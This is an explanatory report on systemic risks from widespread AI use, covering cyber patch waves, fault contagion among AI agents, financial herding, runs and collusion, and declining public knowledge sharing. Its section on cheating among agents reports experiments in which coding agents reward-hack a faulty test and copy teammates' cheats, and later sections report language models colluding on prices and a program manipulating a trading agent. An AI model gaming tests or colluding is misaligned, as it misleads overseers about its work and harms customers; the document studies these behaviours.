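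Finding a flaw before attackers do is a benefit, but organisations must then decide how quickly to install the repair. Installing it at once may break their systems, but testing it for two weeks leaves them exposed to attack during that time. The CrowdStrike failure is a good argument for releasing changes slowly, but there is good reason to hurry when a flaw is serious and attackers may already know about it. When thousands of organisations hurry in the same week, they all make the same change to the same software with little testing.

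The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, had warned of this. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes many old flaws in quick succession, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave these figures in a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

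If one repair in a thousand causes a failure, an organisation that installs ten repairs a month will average one failure about every eight years, while one that installs a thousand a month will average one every month.

### Do AI attack tools create a common shock?

AI-assisted attacks have become more common, but so far they seem to raise the risk for everyone rather than hit everyone at once. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The tools were faster and more thorough than people working without them, and cheap to run at scale. But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything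 it had seen. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attacks are also easy to detect for now.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that attackers were not yet exploiting flaws at a rate that matched the surge in discoveries. Both statements can be true, because attackers seem to be using AI mainly to find organisations with old, familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password or key, rather than to exploit flaws that AI has just uncovered.

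Risk can rise for everyone without everyone failing together, as with the payment firms in the first section. If a new tool raises each of 1,000 firms' daily chance of being successfully attacked from 0.1% to 0.3%, the average rises from one firm a day to three, but the other 997 keep working.

A common shock would also require a weakness that many firms share. If those 1,000 firms all use the same flawed software and half have not fixed it when attackers learn of the flaw, 500 are exposed on the same day. In the past, attackers' working hours limited how many firms they could reach before the repairs were finished. Cheap automated tools let them reach more. The NCSC's evidence shows that the tools are in use across several sectors, but not that attackers have yet used them to exploit a new, widely shared flaw.

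### When a fault spreads by contact

In the CrowdStrike failure, every affected computer received the fault directly from the supplier, not from another computer. AI agents can pass faults to one another because they read and act on each other's messages, code and notes. The early internet worms also spread from machine to machine, but they were programs that copied themselves, whereas an agent may pass on a mistake by writing it in a shared file.

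Whether a fault dies out or spreads depends on R, the average number of new cases each faulty agent causes before someone repairs it. In the simplest model, R is the number of other agents a faulty agent interacts with before repair, multiplied by the chance of passing on the fault each time. If a faulty agent interacts with 20 others and passes the fault on 4% of the time, R is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. Each case causes less than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out. If it interacts with 40 others, R is 1.6 and the outbreak can grow.

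A small change in R near the threshold of 1 can make a large difference. When R is 0.8, one faulty agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases in all, including itself. When R is 1.6, the number of new cases per round would grow about 110-fold over ten rounds if the supply of healthy agents did not run out. Even then, the outbreak can die out early if the first few faulty agents happen not to pass the fault on. If each agent has 40 contacts and a 4% chance of passing the fault to each, the outbreak dies out about 35% of the time.

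The number of contacts depends on how busy the agents are and how long repair takes. If an agent meets c others an hour, passes the fault on with probability p and keeps running for t hours, then

R = c × t × p.

If each agent makes ten contacts an hour and each contact has a 4% chance of transmitting the failure, repair has to take less than two and a half hours to keep R below 1. If the contact rate doubles, repair has to be twice as fast. A company could therefore run agents for months without an outbreak, then have one after adding more connections between them, even though no individual agent had become less reliable.

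Resistant agents also lower R. If R would be 1.6 with every agent vulnerable, the outbreak dies out once more than 37.5% of agents are resistant, because that share of each faulty agent's contacts can't spread the fault. In general, the resistant share must exceed 1 − 1/R. This is one advantage of using different models, provided that they differ in what they will copy.

The model assumes that each agent meets a new set of agents, but real agents may work mostly with the same few. It also treats contacts as separate events, but a single bad entry in a shared file can reach every agent that opens the file.

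Contagion is one of several dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to, for example when pricing programs collude against customers. The paper also lists conditions that make these failures more likely, including network effects, through which errors can spread from agent to agent.

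### Cheating among AI agents

The largest experiments on contagion between agents involve reward hacking on programming tasks, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions banned tricks to get past a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

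In the main model tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked submissions that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The size of the effect varied between models. In one experiment, Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

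| Model | No cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's cheating rate with no cheat in view was 44%, much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions stating that code which passes the visible tests counts as accepted. When Vaid tested this sentence separately on agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated with the sentence and 4 of 68 without it. So some of the cheating in teams came from the instructions rather than from other agents.

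Rejecting cheats only partly protected against copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record copied the idea. Agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had.

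Vaid studied spread over several steps in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked for five rounds and saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first of two programming problems, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

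The planted cheater probably didn't cause all of this. Its six neighbours were about 3% of the 191 agents in each network that were not planted, so it couldn't have directly caused the 11% cheating rate in the first round. Vaid also found that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none when the record was empty. So some agents in the networks seem to have copied the trick, while many discovered it independently. That makes it hard to calculate R from the results.

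On the second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, and Vaid does not explain the difference. Since cheating spread widely on one task and not at all on another in the same kind of network, no single value of R would describe even this one model.

The total of 20,111 agents is higher than the number of distinct agents because Vaid counts an agent again in every round it works. About 80% of the total used GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments are still large, and Vaid chose the design and main measure of each one in advance. The effect of an accepted cheat was also big enough that a smaller count would hardly change the conclusion.

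We can't tell from a laboratory network how often such outbreaks happen in real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that no program could pass without cheating. Real projects have faulty tests too, but nobody knows how often agents encounter them, how many colleagues read the resulting code or how soon a person removes it. R depends on all three. The experiments also counted broken rules but didn't measure damage. A thousand programs that cheat on a test could cause a serious failure if a bank ran them, or no harm if an engineer threw them away.

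One model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time instead of copying it. Adding enough agents like that to a network might keep R below 1. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026), in a different setting, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company that mixes models for protection would have to test which ones resist copying cheats on its own tasks.

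## Does shared use of AI make markets less stable or less competitive?

Shared use of AI could make a market crash faster and deeper, but in experiments AI traders often act less alike than feared. They steady prices in some settings and start runs in others. The evidence of harm to competition is stronger because it includes prices that real petrol stations charged, although the software they used was older than today's AI.

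Traders can affect one another without exchanging messages, unlike the agents in the previous section that copied their teammates' cheats. They all watch the same prices, and every sale changes those prices.

### From one signal to a crash

In February 2024, shares in the taxi-app company Lyft jumped 67% almost at once because of a typing error in its results. Meng and Chen cite this in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) as an example of many programs reacting to the same signal, though nobody has established how many of the buyers were AI models.

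Suppose 100 investment funds each use an AI model to read company news, and every $100 million of net sales lowers a company's share price by 1%. A company publishes an ambiguous report. If the models interpret it differently, 55 funds might each sell $10 million of shares while 45 each buy $10 million. Net sales are $100 million, and the price falls by 1%. If the models all interpret the report the same way, all 100 funds might each sell $10 million of shares. Net sales would be $1 billion, and the price would fall by 10%.

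Now suppose twenty other funds own the same share and use no AI. Each holds $100 million of it, bought with $25 million of its own money and a $75 million loan. The lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of the holding's value. After a 1% fall in the share price, the fund's own money still makes up 24%. After a 10% fall, the holding is worth $90 million and the fund still owes $75 million, leaving $15 million of its own money, or 17%. The lender makes a margin call, which is a demand to put in more cash or repay part of the loan. A fund with no spare cash has to sell $15 million of shares and repay that much of the loan to get back to 20%.

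Those forced sales come to $300 million and push the price down by another 3%, which triggers a second round of margin calls and another $180 million of sales. When the selling stops, the price is about 16% below where it started. With forty indebted funds instead of twenty, it would end about 30% below its starting point. If the models had disagreed about the report, the price would have fallen by 1% and no lender would have made a margin call.

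The example leaves out bargain hunters, who would buy as the price fell, and exchanges, which can halt trading. Such a fall can also happen without AI, since much simpler programs sold into falling markets in the crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010. By the first section's test, the fall would be systemic only if it disrupted a service such as lending, for example because the funds could not repay their banks.

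In the game-theory model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024), AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying weaknesses that finance already has, such as heavy borrowing. This happens partly because AI acts quickly and partly because everyone uses the same data.

### Which features of AI matter most?

The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, published a wider map of these risks in December 2025. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, start from five familiar sources of systemic risk:

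- liquidity mismatch, when a bank or fund promises cash on demand but owns things that take time to sell;
- common exposures, when many institutions depend on the same thing;
- interconnectedness, when institutions owe one another money or rely on one another's services;
- lack of substitutes for an essential service;
- leverage, or investing with borrowed money.

They then rank eleven features of AI by how much each could worsen these risks. The table lists the top five in order, along with the connections that Cecchetti and colleagues draw in a later summary.

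| Feature of AI | Sources of risk it can worsen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of monitoring | Liquidity mismatch, leverage, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes | Supervisors learn only in a crisis that nobody else can provide a service |
| Few providers | Interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, liquidity mismatch | A bank can't easily change provider after a software fault |
| Similar models | Common exposures, leverage, liquidity mismatch | Many investors respond to a shock in the same way |
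| Too much trust | Common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, liquidity mismatch | Users abandon a model together after it makes an error |
| Speed | Common exposures, interconnectedness | Sales spread before anyone can stop them |

The selling chain combines similar models with speed and leverage. Cecchetti and colleagues rank similar models only third, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers. They also describe a run that could start without bad news about any company. People tend to abandon an algorithm quickly once they see it make a mistake, so if users discovered a flaw in a popular model, they might sell the assets they had bought based on its output.

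The ranking is based on argument, not on measured losses or probabilities. Cecchetti and colleagues think that adjusting existing rules, such as how much capital and cash banks must hold, will probably be enough to keep the system resilient.

### How much does finance depend on AI now?

Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey said they had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), gave both figures in a speech on 30 September 2026, reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

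Trading has been largely automated for years. Researchers writing for the ECB attribute 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets to machine-learning algorithms. Meng and Chen give a similar range, 60–80%, for trading algorithms of all kinds, citing papers from 2011 and 2014. Much of today's automated trading may therefore come from older kinds of program, and it is unclear how much depends on recent AI models.

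The ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026) on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study describes growing use of AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. Institutions can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks, for example if a bank detecting stolen cards and a fund picking shares both rent the same model.

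Banks can also be exposed through their borrowers. A bank that uses no AI may have lent to a translation agency whose customers are switching to chatbots, or to a shop that relies on an AI provider. The ECB study includes an indicator of this exposure and finds that a sizeable share of companies, mostly in information technology and finance, face risks or opportunities from AI.

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the cloud market described in the previous section. Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors at about 92%.

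A US export-control order in June 2026 tested Europe's dependence on AI providers on a small scale. The order covered two advanced models, and their provider suspended access to both, abruptly cutting off European users. The provider restored one model weeks later, but access to the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Because the suspension resulted from a government order rather than a technical failure, a backup data centre would not have helped, and a second American supplier could have faced the same kind of order.

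### A formula for the risk

Meng and Chen tried to put numbers on the danger from similar trading models. In their model, systemic risk depends on a quantity they call the coupling,

r = φρβ/λ′,

and the total loss in a crisis is the initial loss multiplied by

M = 1/(1 − r).

The multiplier adds up repeated rounds of loss, as the previous section's formula added up rounds of new faults among AI agents. If r is 0.2, an initial loss of $100 grows to $125 in total.

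| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of investing institutions that use AI | About 0.70 | How similar institutions' shareholdings have become |
| ρ | How alike the AI users' signals are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical) | About 0.60 | How widely returns differ among AI-using institutions |
| β | Feedback from prices to the value that the AI is predicting | About 0.28 | How long gaps between price and estimated value last |
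| λ′ | Effective price impact, or how far a trade moves the price | Not estimated separately | Derived inside the model |

Feedback, the least familiar of the four, occurs when AI models' predictions affect the data used to train later models. Suppose AI models predict that a company will struggle, and investors respond by selling its shares. The lower price makes it harder for the company to raise money, so it does struggle. Developers then train the next models on data that seem to confirm the prediction.

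Meng and Chen's estimates give an r between 0.15 and 0.35, and therefore a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54. A 10% loss would become a 12–15% loss. The multiplier grows faster than the coupling, so doubling r from 0.35 to 0.70 raises the multiplier from 1.54 to 3.33.

These numbers are much less reliable than they look, because none of them comes from observing AI trade. Meng and Chen used 99.5 million records of what American institutions owned between 2013 and 2024, drawn from large investors' quarterly reports. They infer the adoption share from the growing similarity of those holdings. But holdings would also become more similar if institutions bought more of the shares in a popular index without using AI. The feedback estimate has the same weakness, since prices can remain different from a company's estimated value for many reasons. Meng and Chen acknowledge that a proper causal estimate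 would need an outside event that interrupted AI predictions.

Meng and Chen also describe λ inconsistently, in some places as the depth of the market, meaning its capacity to absorb trades, and in others as the inverse of depth, or price impact. If λ is price impact, their formula gives a higher risk when trades move prices less, but in the selling chain the danger comes from trades that move prices a lot. The result also depends heavily on the size of λ′. The three estimates multiply to 0.118, so r falls between 0.15 and 0.35 only if λ′ is between about 0.34 and 0.78.

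One test could have counted against the theory that shared signals spread crises. If crises spread mainly through borrowing, institutions should be forced to sell at different speeds, and their returns should differ more in a crisis than in calm periods. If shared signals are the cause, AI users should make the same mistakes in both crises and calm periods. Among institutions classed as AI users, returns were 1.08 times as spread out in a crisis as in calm periods, which is not a statistically significant increase. Among the others, the ratio was 1.41. These results fit the shared-signal theory, but the data come from quarterly reports, which can't show a crash that begins and ends in an afternoon, and the period contains few crises.

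The formula is more useful for reasoning than for forecasting. It multiplies φ, ρ and β, so wide adoption adds nothing to r if signals are independent or prices have no feedback.

### Do AI investors act alike?

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, written for the ECB and published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested this directly by simulating an investment fund whose customers were all AI systems. Some used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. The others were large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation.

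Each investor chose whether to redeem, which means to sell its shares back to the fund for cash. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and the investors who stay bear that loss. The setting comes from *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the bulletin. If W out of N investors leave, and raising $1 in cash uses up $(1 + c) of assets, each remaining investor keeps this fraction of the original value:

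[N − W(1 + c)]/(N − W).

With 100 investors and c = 0.2, those who stay keep 98% if ten others leave and 80% if fifty leave. Each investor therefore has more reason to leave if it expects others to leave.

In theory, all investors should redeem when the economy is weak enough, and none should when it is strong enough. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor should do what they expect the others to do.

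| Situation | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| No risk that the fund defaults | All switch from staying to redeeming at the same point | Agree in weak and strong economies, but split in between |
| Some risk of default | All redeem, even in a strong economy | The same as without the risk |
| Each gets its own rough information about the economy | Some redeem when it would be better for all to stay | Mostly act alike, close to the theoretical cut-off |

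Q-learning investors redeemed too often because of how they learn. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 four times out of five and nothing when there is a default, for an average of 1.2. A program starts with the correct average and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result. A single default cuts its estimate for staying to 0.96. Redeeming now looks better, so the program rarely stays and seldom gets the results that would correct its estimate. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

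The language models' behavior contradicts the expectation that identical systems behave identically. In the middle range, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. Perhaps surprisingly, giving each copy slightly different information made them act more alike, because it gave them a basis for choosing one prediction over another.

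### Bank runs among language models

AI agents can cause a run on a simulated bank that could have survived if depositors had stayed. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave fifteen AI depositors twelve rounds in which to withdraw their money or leave it in. The bank failed in 77% of trials, and with four of the seven models tested it failed every time. When the agents were lenders deciding whether to renew a company's loans, the company defaulted in 83% of trials.

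This result is fairly consistent with the ECB's, although it looks like the opposite. Fu and colleagues set the bank's finances at the point where its survival depends on what depositors do, which resembles the middle range where Anand and colleagues' language models split. A split had no further effects in the ECB simulation, but in Fu and colleagues' study the first withdrawals weakened the bank, the remaining depositors saw its weaker accounts in the next round, and more of them left.

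The design also made early withdrawals likely. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then drew the action at random. If fifteen cautious depositors each report only a 10% chance, there is a 79% chance that at least one will withdraw in the first round. Every depositor in a trial used the same model, so the results don't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

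Human depositors also run on banks. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. Fu and colleagues had no human group for comparison, so their failure rates are weak evidence of whether AI would make runs more common. They did find that the failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when AI depositors could form a coalition whose members committed to stay, mostly because enough of them joined before withdrawals had built up.

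### Herding and shared information

Language models seem less likely than people to follow a crowd. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. Each trader received a private clue about whether an asset was worth a lot or a little, and could see what earlier traders had done. Traders herded if they ignored their clue and copied the others.

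The AI traders followed their private clue in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They set the clue aside because of earlier trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they tended to bet against the trend. They relied on their own clue too much, since other people's trades can contain useful information.

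The models also shared a weakness. Hansen and Lee normally used neutral colours for the clues. When they reversed the usual convention and used red for a valuable asset and green for a poor one, very few of the models' decisions followed the clue correctly. A human trader might make this mistake too, but a thousand copies of a model would probably all make it at the same time.

The important assumption here is that traders have independent information. A trader who ignores the crowd adds variety only if its information differs from that of other traders. If a thousand funds give the same news article to the same model, they may all sell even though none of them is copying another.

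Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They first gave seven language models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were still correlated across models, and more so among more capable ones, which matches the pattern of shared errors in an earlier section. Averaging the decisions of more and more models would remove only about half of this remaining variation. The link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs.

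They then simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With ordinary commentary, prices became more accurate as the models replaced more traders. Every order the models placed moved the price towards the asset's true value. This was a fairly easy test, since the models had a figure for that value.

The result reversed when eight comments in every round said that the figure was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The commentary was unusually forceful because it told the models to trade on the lower value and was unanimous, whereas real investors usually see some disagreement.

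Someone could try to create such agreement on purpose. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social network. The program learned to use the posts to mislead a trader that followed public mood, and raised its profit by about 50%.

Results from other simulated markets are mixed. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models mostly traded near an asset's true value and rarely produced the booms and crashes that human traders create in the same experiment. The survey describes other simulations in which AI traders produced bubbles, including one with up to 1,000 agents whose optimism spread until it became self-fulfilling. The survey found no study that measured herding by AI agents in a live market.

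The experiments suggest that shared information is a bigger danger than a shared model. Identical language models disagreed when their instructions did not favour one answer, but erred together when they all read the same false claim.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Algorithms can also harm buyers by keeping prices high, even without a crash or an error. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 1,000 litres a day and earns a margin of 10 cents a litre, or €100 a day. If one station lowers its margin to 9 cents, it takes all the customers and earns €180 a day until the other responds.

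If the rival checks prices once a day, the station that cuts its price earns an extra €80 before the rival matches it. After that, the two split the customers again at the lower margin and earn €90 a day each. If the rival's software matches the cut within five minutes, the extra profit is only about 28 cents, and the station then earns €10 a day less than before the cut for as long as prices stay down, so cutting the price no longer pays. The owners have never spoken to each other, so a law against price-fixing agreements may not apply.

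Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Without being programmed to do so, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war before returning to high prices.

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues could not see which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent adjustments. In the study's 2020 version, margins at stations that adopted the software rose by 9% on average, but only where they had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted it and did not change if only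 one had.

Better management doesn't easily explain this pattern. If the software only helped stations predict demand, a station with no competitors should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. The study doesn't establish exactly what the software did, and it involves older programs, not language models. The effect on drivers was modest. If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in margin adds about 2 cents to the price.

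Language models may reach high prices with much less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went, and the models' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices high to avoid a price war. A company could therefore unintentionally raise prices across its market by giving its model a harmless-looking instruction.

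Later work has extended these results to finance, again in simulations. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which interacting language models colluded in simulated financial societies. Hansen and Lee describe a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs learned to coordinate their trades and earn more than they could have in a competitive market.

Algorithms can coordinate without an agreement in both collusion and bank runs, but the incentives differ. Anand and colleagues point out that coordinating on prices benefits sellers, while investors who all rush to redeem make themselves worse off. A fund therefore has good reason to replace a program that rushes to redeem, but a petrol station has little reason to replace one that earns it more money. Pressure to change the petrol station's program would have to come from customers or regulators.

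Higher petrol prices meet two of the three conditions in the first section's test, because they come from interaction between systems and affect drivers who never chose the software. They don't meet the third, because motorists can still buy petrol. The harm would become systemic if competition stopped holding down prices across a large part of the economy, but there is no evidence of that so far.

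### Overvalued AI companies

A crash in the shares of AI companies is a separate danger. In its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB noted that current share prices depend on very ambitious profit expectations and that AI firms are taking on more debt. It also pointed to circular financing, as when a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Such deals make it hard to tell how much demand there would be without them.

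The risk of a fall in AI-related assets comes from how investors value and finance AI companies, and it would exist even if no fund manager used AI. Similar trading models could also cause a crash in shares outside the AI industry, such as those of a railway or a bank. The ECB thinks that euro area banks have limited direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but that losses could reach them through investment funds and other non-bank firms with which they have close links.

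The two dangers could occur together. If a large AI company reported disappointing profits, its shares would fall because investors had paid too much for them. They might fall further because thousands of models processed the same report and sold within the same minute.

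## What does mass use of AI do to the information people share?

Mass use of AI has probably sharply reduced how much programmers write for one another in public, and it has made some kinds of writing less reliable evidence about the sender. It is much less certain that shared information as a whole has become worse.

Many people depend on public information, but nobody is obliged to maintain it. When a programmer posts a question on a public site, the discussion also helps anyone who later searches for the same problem. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer comes sooner, but nobody else can read it. This is an externality like those in the first section, because the person choosing where to ask has no reason to consider the loss to later searchers. AI can also make a shared resource harder to use by filling it with text that takes seconds to write and much longer to check,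 or it can make people's contributions more alike.

### Asking in private

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Posting was already declining, so *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with four similar ones whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, Segmentfault, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

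The method assumes that all five sites would have followed similar paths without ChatGPT. For example, if posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and 10% on the other sites, Stack Overflow would have 70% of its posts left instead of the expected 90%, a relative fall of 22%. The actual relative fall averaged 15% over the six months and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The average could plausibly lie anywhere between 5% and 24%. Some users of the comparison sites must also have turned to ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too low.

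Posts about widely used programming languages such as Python fell the most. ChatGPT had more examples of these languages to learn from, so this pattern fits a switch to AI better than a general loss of interest in the site.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has since fallen much further, according to counts from the site's public database in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

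| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

AI can't be the only cause. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates the decline from about June 2020 and describes moderation that made it hard for newcomers to post a question without having it closed. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, people would still have asked about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

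Not all of the difference should be attributed to people asking AI instead, though, because a question site's decline can also reinforce itself. With fewer experts answering, people have less reason to ask, and with fewer questions, experts stop visiting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their estimate beyond spring 2023, because good models had by then become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics. The steepest part of the fall came later, so there is no unaffected group to compare it with.

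The loss matters less if the missing questions are ones the site had already answered. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics the site already covered well.

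Han and colleagues conclude that AI wears away easy knowledge first, while harder knowledge persists. This is right about each type's share of questions but misleading about the number of questions. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell by about 70% between 2022 and 2025, and basic ones by about 98%.

Experts have also contributed less. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release.

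Researchers have measured the fall in contributions, but so far the harm to programmers is only inferred. The site still has its roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and a programmer with a new problem can usually ask an AI model. By the first section's test, this is not yet systemic harm. It would become systemic if AI models gave worse answers about new tools because nobody was discussing those tools in public.

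### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost readers to AI, but there is little sign so far that it has lost many editors to it. Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results to all American users in May 2024, but did not show them by default in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this difference to compare search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same with French. Visits to the English articles fell by about 5% more than visits to the German or French versions, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

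The effect on people who saw a summary must have been larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. In an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, described by PPC Land, clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8% when a summary appeared.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views of Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, according to the Pew Research Center. The foundation had just improved its bot detection because some programs that collect text had been counted as human readers. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* notes that the foundation blamed social media as well as AI. Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2026), puts more weight on younger people's habit of scrolling through short items instead of searching, and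 calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release, to 202,000 in 2025.

Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, because people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it. The evidence for this step is weak:

- *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six language editions from countries with access to ChatGPT with six from countries without it, and found no significant drop in reading or editing.
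- *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost readers compared with other articles, but the results on editing were inconclusive.
- Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, studied almost 25 years of edits. Editing peaked around 2007. Edits to policy pages dropped by 22% relative to edits to articles when ChatGPT came out, but the long-term trend did not change.

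Reeves and colleagues used article editing as their baseline, so they would have missed a decline that affected articles and policy pages equally. They found that the busiest 1% of editors now do a larger share of most kinds of work. Wikipedia could therefore suffer badly if fairly few of these editors left, for any reason.

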